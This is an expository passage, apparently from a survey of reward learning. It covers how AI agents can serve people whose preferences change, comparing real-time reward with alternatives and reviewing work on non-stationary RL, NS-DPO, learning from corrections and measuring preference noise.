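If a person's wishes are part of the state of the world, a single fixed reward function $R(s,\theta,a,s')$ can assign a high value to vegetables when she wants vegetables and to flowers when she wants flowers. The agent then faces a standard MDP, where the usual objective is to maximize total reward, so changing wishes can seem to pose no real problem.

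Carroll and colleagues answer that this either adopts real-time reward without arguing for it or leaves the choice of objective open. A transition from $(s_t,\theta_t)$ to $(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})$ can be scored with either $\theta_t$ or $\theta_{t+1}$. MDP theory doesn't require $\theta_t$, though it seems the natural choice. If the agent used $\theta_{t+1}$ instead, the flower self in the garden example would judge step 2 as well as steps 3, 4 and 5. The best possible total would then be 8, which requires flowers to be in bloom by step 2. The agent could plant flowers at the start and never grow a vegetable.

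The enlarged state also allows a reward function that ignores θ and always scores outcomes as the vegetable self would. Adding θ to the state gives the agent information about the person's wishes, but someone still has to decide how that information affects the score.

A single function of $(s,\theta)$ also makes it easy to overlook what the DR-MDP records about the other selves. For example, suppose Alice's work shifts determine when she is hungry, so the agent cannot influence her hunger. When she is hungry, she values a burger at 3. When she is calm again, she feels its effects and gives each affected step $-1$. Her calm self also strongly objects to her eating the burger at all, and gives that $-10$.

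Under real-time reward, the assistant orders the burger if the effects last for two calm steps, since $3-2=1$, and refuses if they last for four, since $3-4=-1$. The $-10$ never counts, because Alice is not calm when she eats. Her advance request that the assistant refuse doesn't count either, so if the assistant does refuse, it is only because of how she will feel later.

### The planting date depends on the units

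Real-time reward adds one self's marks to another's, so it needs a common scale. In the garden, let a step of vegetables be worth $v$ to the vegetable self and a step of flowers be worth $f$ to the flower self. Then

- replanting at step 2 earns $v+3f$;
- replanting at step 3 earns $2v+2f$.

The first total is larger exactly when $f$ is greater than $v$. With $v=1$ and $f=2$, the agent replants at step 2. Dividing all of the flower self's numbers by four gives $f=0.5$. She still ranks all plans the same way and would accept the same gambles, but the totals are now 2.5 and 3, so the agent waits until step 3.

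The difference is only one step because planting takes one step. Suppose instead that replacing an old orchard with a new one takes ten years, during which the land yields nothing. Starting a year earlier loses one year of the old fruit and gains one year of the new. The agent starts ten years before the wish changes if the later self assigns the higher number to a year of fruit, and when the wish changes if the earlier self does. A change of units can therefore move the start by ten years.

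If the agent can't influence how her wishes change, the marks her different selves give need a common unit but not a common zero. If the flower self added 20 to every mark, the best plan would stay the same, just as it does when a bad mood beyond the agent's control takes points off everything. But if the agent could influence her wishes, it could collect the extra 20 by turning her into the flower self sooner.

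People's own ratings may not supply that unit. Suppose the woman goes through the same change every year and learns how the agent uses her ratings. In spring she can protect her vegetables for another step by rating them 3 instead of 1. In summer she can get her flowers back on time the following year by rating them 4 instead of 2. The next spring she has a reason to rate her vegetables higher still. Carroll and colleagues describe this as strategic voting between selves, and point out that the ratings never settle. They raise this as an objection to the suggestion that a self with a lot to lose would report larger numbers. The selves can be put on a common scale in other ways, but each way requires a further judgement about how much each self should count.

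### A plan that no self wants

The sum can also go wrong when nobody disputes the units. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which real-time reward requires the opposite of what every self wants. In one state of mind, a person gives 5 to each step at which the agent does nothing and 0 to each step at which it intervenes. In the other, the scores are 25 and 20. Both selves want the agent to do nothing, but intervening puts the person in the second state of mind, where every score is 20 higher. The agent therefore maximizes the sum by intervening at every step except the last.

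That example depends on the agent's influence over the person's state of mind. Without that influence, the agent would collect the extra 5 for doing nothing. But a similar failure can occur even when the agent causes none of the change.

Suppose an agent handles publicity for a politician who changes parties between step 0 and step 1, for his own reasons. At each step, the agent can publish an attack on the party he does not belong to at that time. His earlier and later selves each gain 1 from the attack published at their own step and lose 10 from the other attack, which targets their own party.

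| What the agent publishes | Step-0 self, whole episode | Step-1 self, whole episode | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Only the second | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| Both attacks | −9 | −9 | 2 |

The agent publishes both attacks, for a real-time total of 2. Each self scores the whole episode at −9 and would rather the agent had published neither. Real-time reward therefore violates unanimity, the condition that an agent does not choose a plan when every self prefers some other available plan. It leaves out the losses of 10 because each falls in a period that belongs to the other self, so the agent would publish both attacks even if each loss were 1,000.

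The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what suits it and both end up worse off. But the failure can also occur when the selves agree on the best plan. If the agent has to book the attacks as a pair at step 0, it can publish only both or neither. The two selves then have the same favourite plan, which is to publish neither, and the case is no longer normatively ambiguous, but an agent optimizing real-time reward still publishes both.

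Such failures cannot happen if no self cares what the agent does in another self's period. Each self's score for the whole episode then comes entirely from its own steps, and the real-time total is the sum of those scores. If every self preferred another plan, that plan would have a higher total and the agent would have chosen it. Real-time reward is therefore safest for wishes that are mostly about the present, such as how warm a room should be, and least safe for political, religious and moral commitments, which usually also cover the person's past and future conduct.

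Someone could defend the agent by denying that the losses of 10 are harms. *A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) describes a view called concurrentism, on which a satisfied desire adds to a person's well-being only if the person has the desire when it is satisfied. The politician does not yet mind the first attack when it appears, and the second frustrates a wish he no longer has. On this view, real-time reward correctly measures how well off he is, and the −9s measure only what he would have said about the whole episode. This defence is coherent, but it changes the agent's task from doing what the person wants to promoting the person's welfare. It also assumes that welfare at different moments can be added up.

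### Does a life's welfare add up?

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is generally not the sum of the well-being in its moments. He compares two lives with equal amounts of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins happily and declines into misery. He thinks most people would consider the rising life better, although the two would be equally good if a life were worth the sum of its moments. According to Dorsey (2015), many philosophers have found this judgement so plausible that they treat it as decisive evidence against adding up well-being within a life.

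Giving extra weight to later years would fit the judgement about the two lives, but Velleman thinks it misses the reason for that judgement. If a politician knew nothing else about his life, he might not care whether his ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care whether they rewarded a long struggle or came before a sudden fall. Winning an election after years of effort can add more to his life than winning the lottery and retiring, even if both make him equally well off from day to day.

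In another of Velleman's examples, a person's wishes change. In one life, ten years of an unhappy marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the first marriage gradually becomes happy. Suppose each day of one life is as good as the corresponding day of the other. The person who remarries has given up the wish for the first marriage to succeed and has new wishes, which are fulfilled. Velleman still thinks the life with one marriage may be better, because the early efforts led to a happy marriage. If each day's reward matches that day's well-being, real-time reward gives both lives the same total.

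His explanation is that we judge how someone is doing at a moment without considering how that moment interacts with events at other times, so we can't combine these judgements by simple arithmetic. He compares this to estimating how unusual a person is. Someone with red hair and a hot temper is not doubly unusual if the two traits tend to go together, and judging appearance and temperament separately would miss that connection.

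This counts only partly against real-time reward, because Velleman also defends judgements made from within a moment. He argues that people live through their lives one moment at a time, so what is good for someone at a moment really is good for them, even if it contributes little to their life as a whole. He would therefore accept that each self has authority over its own moment, but not that adding up the selves' judgements shows how well the whole episode went.

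James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) raises a related doubt, rejecting the idea of assessing a way of life by "totting up" many small, short-term utilities. But as Velleman reads him, Griffin objects only to the order of the calculation. On this reading, we should first value the whole life and then value each part by what it contributes, so the parts still add up to the whole. The order matters for an agent because it would need the woman's judgement of the whole episode before it could score a single step, and it could not work out that judgement by asking her each day how she likes the garden.

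Hersch and Weltman defend the view that a life is worth the sum of its moments, but they count more than present enjoyment in each moment. They think a person's well-being at a moment also depends on how the past bears on the present and on what she expects, or could expect, from the future. A Nobel Prize might bring its winner little pleasure, because she is anxious beforehand, stunned on the day and too modest to dwell on it later. It can still improve every moment from then on, because each one follows decades of work that the prize has rewarded. The same approach can handle the two marriages. If the first one becomes happy, every happy day has extra value because of the struggle that led to it.

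An agent can use this reply if the state $s$ includes whatever parts of the past affect the value of the present, and possibly the person's expectations too. Bellman's method still works, but the state may grow until it contains most of the person's history. Somebody also has to decide which expectations count. At step 2 in the garden, the woman does not expect to want flowers, so if only her actual expectations matter, digging up the vegetables does her no good yet. If it matters what she could reasonably expect, she may already be better off.

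If the state includes enough history, additivity also rules out very little, because the agent can receive any score for a whole episode as a single reward at the end. Hersch and Weltman thus make it more plausible that some set of momentary values adds up correctly, but it remains doubtful that an agent would learn those values from ratings of the present moment.

Even if the values of moments can be added up, a person's wish at a moment may be a poor guide to that moment's value. The philosopher Mariqueo-Russell argues that a simple concurrentist theory misjudges fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in the strength of a desire. He thinks a desire theory can avoid the problem if the effect of satisfying a desire depends on its average strength and on how long the person has it. On such a theory, Alice's burger would be worth less than 3 if her craving lasted an hour, and keeping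 to her diet could be worth more than her enthusiasm for it on any particular day. An agent that adopted this adjustment would no longer be maximizing $U_{\text{RT}}$ as defined above, and it would have to track how long she had held each wish.

### Two variants designed to prevent influence

Carroll and colleagues worry most about real-time reward because it can give an agent an incentive to change what people want. They consider two modified versions that refer to how a person would have developed if the agent had done nothing.

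The constrained version maximizes the same sum, but only over policies that do not alter the person's natural development. Under outside change, every policy meets this condition, so the constrained version is identical to real-time reward. It is therefore also sensitive to units and violates unanimity.

The other version, called natural shifts, scores each step with a mixture of reward functions. Each one's weight is the probability that the person would have held it at that step if left alone:

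$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

If the path of θ is certain, the reward function the person holds at each step has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the formula reduces to $U_{\text{RT}}$. The path is certain in the original garden, where the agent replants at step 2 under both objectives.

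The two can differ when the woman's wishes change at random and the agent can observe what she comes to want. Suppose she comes to want flowers at step 3 with probability 0.6. Under natural shifts, each later step of vegetables is worth $0.4\times1=0.4$ and each later step of flowers is worth $0.6\times2=1.2$. These values stay the same even after the agent learns what she wants. Replanting at step 2 scores 4.6, replanting at step 3 scores 4.4, and never replanting scores 3.2. The agent therefore plants flowers at step 2 and keeps them, even if the woman still wants vegetables.

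The real-time agent waits until step 3 to see what the person wants. It replants if she wants flowers and keeps the vegetables if she doesn't, for an expected total of 5.6. By the same measure, the natural-shifts plan earns 4.6, because natural shifts fixes its weights before anyone knows what she will want. If the agent could observe neither θ nor anything correlated with it, the two objectives would again agree, since it could not adapt its actions to her wishes.

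### Systems that learn from live reactions

Developers can end up optimizing real-time reward without choosing to, by collecting feedback as people use a system. Carroll and colleagues give the example of recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning. The system receives a reward each time a user clicks or watches something, and the user reacts according to what they want at that moment. A system that maximizes total engagement over a long period is therefore implicitly maximizing $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$.

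The match depends on some idealized assumptions: a user's history reveals enough about their present state of mind, people in the same state change in the same way, and the training data covers the situations the system will encounter. Otherwise the system learns a mixture of many people's reactions at different times.

Most recommenders choose one item at a time without planning ahead, but some may still approach the same objective. If a system picks each video for its predicted effect on the length of the whole session, and its developers keep retraining it on new data, its predictions gradually come to include the effects of its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, the system would converge to the policy a long-term planner would choose.

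Other systems fit real-time reward less exactly. In TAMER, a method for training robots, a person rates the robot's behaviour while watching it, so the reward reflects the person's view at that moment. But the robot may not be serving that person. A chatbot would fit better if its user rated every reply during a conversation and its developers trained it to maximize the sum of those ratings.

A recommender is a doubtful case of outside change, since what it shows people can alter what they like. But using clicks as a common unit would cause trouble even without that influence. Suppose a woman's working hours determine her mood. In the morning she reads two long articles with great interest, and in the evening she is tired and clicks on ten short ones she barely cares about. Her news app downloads a single selection overnight, which can suit only the morning or the evening. The app maximizes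 clicks, so it chooses the evening selection by ten to two. She might gladly give up all ten short articles for one of the long ones, but the app counts every click equally.

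## Following a reward that must be learned while it drifts

The agent that maximizes real-time reward plants flowers at step 2 because it knows what the woman wants now and what she will want next. A real assistant usually knows neither and has to infer θ from clicks, ratings, complaints and corrections. θ may have changed by the time the assistant has enough evidence to be confident.

### A hidden wish

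Suppose the agent asks the woman at every step which crop she would rather have, and her answer matches her actual wish four times out of five. The rest of the time she is distracted or misreads the question. If her wish never changed, the agent could count her answers, and each new one would tend to make it more certain of what she wants. But if her wish can change, an old answer may reflect a wish she no longer has.

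An agent that knows how often wishes change and how often answers are wrong can combine the answers correctly with Bayes' rule. Let $b_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to θ after the answer at step $t$. When the next answer $y$ arrives, the agent computes

$$b_{t+1}(\theta')\ \propto\ P(y\mid\theta')\sum_{\theta}P(\theta'\mid\theta)\,b_t(\theta)$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The sum allows for the chance that the wish has changed since the last answer, and the factor in front of it brings in the new answer.

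Suppose the wish switches between the two crops with probability 1/20 at each step. After a long run of "vegetables", the agent is 98 per cent sure that she wants vegetables. One "flowers" lowers this to 78 per cent, a second in a row to 43 per cent and a third to 16 per cent, so the agent needs two contrary answers before it considers flowers more likely. If she changes her mind only once in a thousand steps, it needs five. The agent is therefore slower to detect a change of mind in a person who rarely has one.

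The agent may also dig up vegetables that she still wants, because there is a 4 per cent chance that any two answers in a row are both wrong. It can wait for more answers, but then it will respond later to a real change.

An agent seldom knows either of these rates, so researchers have looked for methods that do well without them. They usually judge these methods by regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than a stated comparison policy would.

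### Static and dynamic regret

Static regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy. In the garden, a fixed policy assigns one action to each condition of the bed and never changes, whatever the step. If Π is the set of such policies, and $U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)$ is again the real-time reward for the whole episode, then

$$\text{static regret}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)]$$

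Dynamic regret lets the comparison policy change at every step:

$$\text{dynamic regret}=\max_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{H-1}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{H-1}}[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)]$$

In both cases the comparison policy starts with its own bare bed, so the agent's mistakes don't affect it. In the original garden, the best single crop is flowers, which earns 6, and the best plan that switches crops earns 7.

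| What the agent does | Reward by the wishes held at each step | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables throughout | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flowers throughout | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Vegetables, then plants flowers at step 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Vegetables, then plants flowers at step 2 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

Static and dynamic regret both score the agent by real-time reward, so each step counts by the wishes the person holds at that step. They differ only in the policy they compare the agent with. An agent with zero dynamic regret maximizes real-time reward, with all the faults of that objective. For example, the publicity agent that attacks both of the politician's parties has zero dynamic regret.

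Zero static regret is a weak guarantee when a wish changes permanently. Suppose the garden lasts for thousands of steps, and the woman wants vegetables for the first half and flowers for the second. Growing flowers throughout earns about 1 per step on average, while changing crops halfway earns about 1.5. An agent with zero static regret could earn only as much as the best single crop, a third less than was possible.

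### Guarantees for a changing reward

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour proved an early guarantee of the static kind in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Their model lets the reward function change after every step, even adversarially, while the effects of actions stay the same. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who can predict demand but not the outside forces that alter prices and storage costs.

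Even-Dar and colleagues build on "expert" algorithms, which keep a weight for each of several options and raise the weights of those that have done well. They put one such algorithm in each state to choose among the actions there. Treating every fixed policy as an option would be impractical, since a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ of them. Each algorithm learns from estimates of the actions' long-run values, which include later effects. The weights change slowly, so the world has time to settle under each new policy.

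For rewards between 0 and 1, they show that over $T$ steps the average shortfall per step against the best fixed policy is at most

$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log|A|}{T}}+\frac{4\tau}{T}$$

Here τ is the mixing time, which measures how long the effects of the starting state last. The bound does not depend on the number of states, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it.

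The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know how its actions affect the world, and after each step it must learn the whole reward function for that step, including the rewards for actions it didn't take. The effect of the starting state must also eventually fade under every fixed policy. The garden fails this last condition because a policy of keeping whatever is in the bed keeps the first crop forever. A frost that kills the crop at about one step in ten would fix this and make τ about 10. But with three actions, the bound would then take about 180,000 steps to fall below 1, the most that any step can yield. The result shows that learning is possible in the long run, but it is of little use for a single summer.

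*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives a guarantee on dynamic regret for an agent that doesn't know how its actions affect the world and sees only the reward for what it actually did. Both the rewards and the effects of actions may drift, but the drift doesn't depend on the agent's policy, which matches outside change.

No agent can follow a reward that changes arbitrarily and without limit, so Cheung and colleagues bound the total change. They adopt the idea of a "variation budget" from earlier work on problems with a single state. The budget for rewards is

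$$B_r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\left|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\right|$$

and a similar sum, $B_p$, covers the effects of actions. If we halve the garden's rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1, each change of wish uses 1 unit of $B_r$, because a step of flowers goes from 0 to 1 or back. Many small changes can use as much of the budget as one large change.

Their algorithm estimates rewards and effects from a sliding window of recent observations and forgets everything older. It then plans optimistically, as if the most favourable world consistent with those observations were the real one. A simple version of this can go wrong, because in the estimated world some states may seem to take about as many steps to reach as the window is long. Cheung and colleagues prevent this by widening the range of worlds that the algorithm considers. Apart from logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is then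 at most of order

$$T\left(\frac{B_r+B_p}{T}\right)^{1/4}D\,\sqrt{A}\;S^{2/3}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $D$ is the largest diameter of the problem over time, meaning the expected number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. A second algorithm tunes the first as it goes and achieves the same rate without knowing the budgets. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) extends the approach to problems that describe states by a list of features, again using a budget that covers both slow drift and sudden switches.

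With a fixed budget, the average regret per step shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so it takes sixteen times as many steps to halve it. If the wish keeps changing at a steady rate, the budget and the bound both grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also requires a finite diameter, so it doesn't cover an agent that may do something irreversible while it is still learning, such as planting a permanent crop like the Jerusalem artichokes.

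Cheung and colleagues also use a slightly different comparison from the best changing plan. For each step, they take the long-run average reward an agent could earn if that step's reward function lasted forever, and they add up these averages. In the garden, the total is $3\times1+3\times2=9$, which no agent can earn because planting takes time. They prove that when the budgets are small, their total cannot fall far below the best achievable total. However, their total can be well above what any agent can achieve. If the wish alternates forever, their comparison averages 1.5 per step and the best possible plan averages 1, so even an agent that knew everything would have a regret of 0.5 per step.

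### Forgetting old feedback

A learner that assumes a fixed reward gives equal weight to every signal it has received. Suppose it has received 100 signals of an old wish and then starts to receive signals of a new one. After $n$ new signals, the new wish makes up $n/(100+n)$ of the average, so the estimate needs 100 new signals to move halfway to the new wish. With more old signals it would need more new ones, so the longer the agent has served someone, the more slowly it responds to a change.

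Discounting shortens the lag. If each signal counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the new wish's share of the total weight after $n$ signals is about $1-0.9^n$, which passes one half at the seventh signal. But the estimate then rests mostly on recent signals, so random errors affect it more. With a discount of $\gamma$ and independent errors of equal variance, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ signals, or 19 signals when $\gamma = 0.9$.

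| Method | New signals needed to reach halfway | Equivalent number of signals in a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 100 old signals | 100 | 100 before the change |
| Discount of 0.99 | 69 | 199 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 7 | 19 |
| Discount of 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the last 14 signals | 7 | 14 |

The figures for discounting assume a long history of the old wish. The best discount factor depends on how long a person's wishes last. It should be close to 1 if they last for years and much lower if they last a week. The Bayesian agent automatically discounts old answers at a suitable rate, but only because it knows how often the wish changes.

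*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies discounting to language models. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Ordinary DPO assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, so it treats conflicts between newer and older comparisons as labelling noise. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies the training loss for a comparison made at time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

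Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO by simulating drift in existing datasets. In one set-up, they used one published reward model to label the preferred response in older comparisons and another to label it in newer ones, with either a sudden or a gradual changeover. The two models differed on matters such as safety and reasoning. NS-DPO did significantly better than methods that ignore time, and it matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift.

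These tests define the right target as the reward at time $T$. NS-DPO gives the latest comparisons the most weight, with no check on whether they deserve it. If tired annotators chose carelessly in the last week of data collection, that week's choices would still count most. Son and colleagues also list changes in who gives the feedback as one cause of drift, and such changes may move the average preference even though nobody has changed their mind.

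They note that their approach resembles two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. It gives special authority to present preferences. But developers train the model once and then deploy it unchanged, so future users will interact with a model aligned to past preferences. With discounting, the model starts from more up-to-date wishes at step 0, and from then on it follows something close to the initial reward.

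### Learning from corrections

An assistant that stays in contact with its user can keep learning after deployment. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from questions the assistant asks before it acts with learning from corrections the user makes afterwards.

Asking questions works well when the assistant is uncertain, but after a person's wishes change, it may be confidently wrong. An assistant that has learned that Kate likes Coke has no reason to ask her again on the day she starts to prefer Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that a policy that never uses feedback after acting makes errors in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, even if the user's preference changes only once. A policy that updates after its first error following each change makes at most of order $K$ errors over $K$ changes.

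The proof of the first part uses two actions, one that is right until a randomly chosen step and another that is right from then on. Nothing the assistant sees before acting depends on when the switch happens, so its actions can't depend on the timing either. Even the best sequence of actions is wrong about a quarter of the time on average, which means at least 25 expected errors over 100 rounds. An assistant that learns from its first correction makes at most one error.

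For the second part, Liang and colleagues assume that each correction reveals the right action. If the woman's corrections were right only four times out of five, an assistant that updated after every one would sometimes replace a true belief with a false one. Liang and colleagues say their system does not explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. The theorem also counts each error once and assumes that actions have no lasting effects. In the alternating garden, where every replanting takes a step, acting on each correction immediately would still leave the woman with nothing.

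They tested four assistants on simulated users. In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch or put away the right object for 40 users, with 30 tasks each in every phase. In the shopping tasks, an assistant chose among three products or bought nothing for 20 users, with 45 tasks each per phase. After the assistants had learned the users' preferences, Liang and colleagues replaced those preferences. Alex, for example, had wanted herbal tea when drowsy and now wanted an energy drink. The assistants then had another chance to learn. These are their success rates in tests without feedback, in per cent:

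| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory at all. It had stored confident notes about the old preferences, so it rarely asked about the new ones. It did better in shopping, but still much worse than the assistants that accepted corrections.

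The right target is always the user's current preference, and the simulation makes the change in that preference real, sudden and large. The results show that corrections help an assistant recover from such a change, but not whether the assistant could distinguish one from a real person's passing moods.

### Learning only about what the agent shows

Corrections are especially informative because they can include the right answer, while a rating shows only how much someone liked what the agent did. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) study learning from ratings with a system that summarizes product reviews. The system represents a shopper's interests as weights on ten aspects of a product, picks review sentences to match, and gets a single score for each summary. A high score raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasized, and a low score reduces them.

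Roy and colleagues simulated a shopper whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another over a fixed period. They tested one version of the system that always chose the sentences that scored best by its current estimate, with a penalty for repetition, and another that added some randomness. Both lagged behind the change, but the version with randomness gradually shifted its weight to the new aspect, while the other recovered less well.

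The likely reason is that the system learns only about what it shows. If it keeps choosing sentences about the old interest, it can learn from the falling scores that something is wrong, but not what the shopper now wants. Occasionally showing something else gives up a little reward but gives the system a chance to find out. Similarly, a gardening agent that receives ratings only of the present crop and grows only vegetables may learn that the woman has lost interest in them without learning that she wants flowers. The system's updates also get smaller over time, which helps it settle on a stable preference but makes a late change harder to follow.

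Roy and colleagues also prove a bound on a form of dynamic regret. It depends on the path variation, the total distance that the true weights travel:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

With suitable settings, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as $(1+V_T)\log T/\sqrt T$. But this regret is calculated using a stand-in for the shopper's satisfaction, which the system builds from the scores it received. The true weights need not be the best by that measure, so the regret can be negative. Roy and colleagues say their analysis does not show that the system recovers the shopper's true preferences. Their simulation gives more direct evidence of tracking, though again only for a change that they built in and treated as the right target.

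### When the standard moves but the wish does not

People can also rate the same thing differently because they have come to expect more. Someone training a robot to find an object may at first praise it for looking around and later mark it down for the same behaviour, even though her goal has not changed.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses recordings of 50 people who rated game-playing agents continuously for five or ten minutes per game. Very similar behaviour often got very different ratings at different times. The method therefore compares ratings only within windows of ten samples, which cover five seconds. It compares all 45 pairs in each window and treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range. A reward model then learns from these comparisons.

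We can see why this helps by writing a rating as the value of the behaviour plus a standard that moves, $f_t=R(\text{behaviour}_t)+c_t$. If $c_t$ barely changes within five seconds, it cancels when we subtract one rating from another. (Roy and colleagues' system does something similar by subtracting a moving average of recent scores from each new one.)

After the people had left, the reward model took over and guided the agents for another 15 minutes in one game and 50 minutes in the other two. With ratings from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the method did better in all three games than an earlier one that tried to predict the raw ratings. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the 5 per cent margin. With ratings from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than the earlier one in a treasure-hunting game. A second version,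 in which the 50 reward models vote on each comparison, did best with both groups and beat rewards designed by experts in two of the games.

Short windows remove the effect of a change in a person's standards, but not of a change in what she wants. If a woman prefers vegetables for the first half of a session and flowers for the second, the early and late windows will show opposite preferences, and a model that weights them equally will estimate that she has no preference. Voting assumes that the target is what the group agrees on, so people who haven't changed their minds can outvote someone who really has. The change in the example also isn't purely external, since people may raise their standards because the agent has improved.

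It is hard to tell from ratings alone which kind of change has happened. A person could score similar behaviour differently because their standard has risen, they want something new or their attention has lapsed. Short windows help, which suggests that ratings made close together are more consistent, but any of these three causes could explain that.

### Measuring how people change

Most of these experiments simulate the change. *Moral Change or Noise?*, which separates legitimate changes of moral preference from arbitrary ones, also measured how much real people's answers varied. The analysis covered 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order.

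On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The models from different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

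This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers grouped participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the type of AI model, than the 147 who were stable in both. In three of the four tests, the unstable group's errors also grew as time passed after training.

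Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. If they were working out what mattered to them, an AI system should follow their later answers. If they were getting tired, their earlier, more careful answers could be the better guide. *Moral Change or Noise?* does not assume that the latest preference is the right target, and concludes that choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct. A developer has to know whether a change is legitimate or random before choosing a method, because methods such as NS-DPO suit legitimate change, while error-robust methods suit random variation.

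Repeating questions can help with part of this. If someone answers the same question differently twice within an hour, noise is the likely cause. If her answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, something has probably changed. The study collected both kinds of repetition, but its stability score pools them. Even a lasting change could come from reflection, a habit of answering quickly or a week-long mood. To tell these apart, the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

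Two weeks is also a short time for anyone's moral views to change, and the participants were not medical professionals. The study shows that the noise can be substantial, but it does not measure how far a person's values typically drift over the years a long-term assistant might serve them.

### A person who is also learning

A person's choices can change in a lasting way even though what is good by her own standards stays the same, because she may still be finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They assume that she has one fixed, true reward function and ask what an observer can infer from her choices while she is learning it.

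The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning her average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do well by recommending whatever she chose last. In the case without states, with rewards scaled to a range of 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1. But no method can reliably learn how much she values each option. For any method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to time. Someone who soon settles on flowers gives little sign of whether she finds vegetables worthless or nearly as good. An agent that only has to pick her favourite doesn't need to know this, but a real-time planner does, because how much she values each option determines when it should replant.

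An observer can learn more from a person who still sometimes chooses her second-best options. In the Boltzmann model, she chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is her current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher estimate. How often she chooses each option then reveals the differences in reward. If β is 1 and she ends up choosing flowers 73 per cent of the time and vegetables 27 per cent, flowers are worth about $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx1$ more to her than vegetables. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if her estimates approach the truth quickly enough, an observer can recover the rewards by averaging over her whole history, up to a constant that choices can't reveal.

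A plain average of past choices lags behind a drifting wish, but it works for a person who is learning. Her early mistakes become a smaller share of the record as she makes more choices, and the larger number of choices reduces the noise. An agent that multiplied the weight of old choices by 0.9 with each new one would reduce the effect of early mistakes sooner, but its estimate would always be as noisy as an average of 19 choices.

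The gardener asks for vegetables three times and then for flowers three times, whether her wish changed or she had always preferred flowers and only found this out at step 3. If her wish changed, vegetables were worth 1 per step to her at the start, and the best plan by real-time reward grows vegetables first and earns 7. If she had always preferred flowers, her first three requests were mistakes. By her true reward function, growing flowers throughout would have earned 10, and the vegetables-first plan would have earned only 6.

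None of the methods for tracking drift can distinguish these two histories using only her requests. The agent could ask her at step 3 whether she now wishes it had planted flowers from the beginning, but her answer might not settle which history occurred. A woman whose tastes had really changed could also say yes, because the flower self wants flowers at every step, including past ones.

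## Final reward: judging the whole episode by what the person wants at the end

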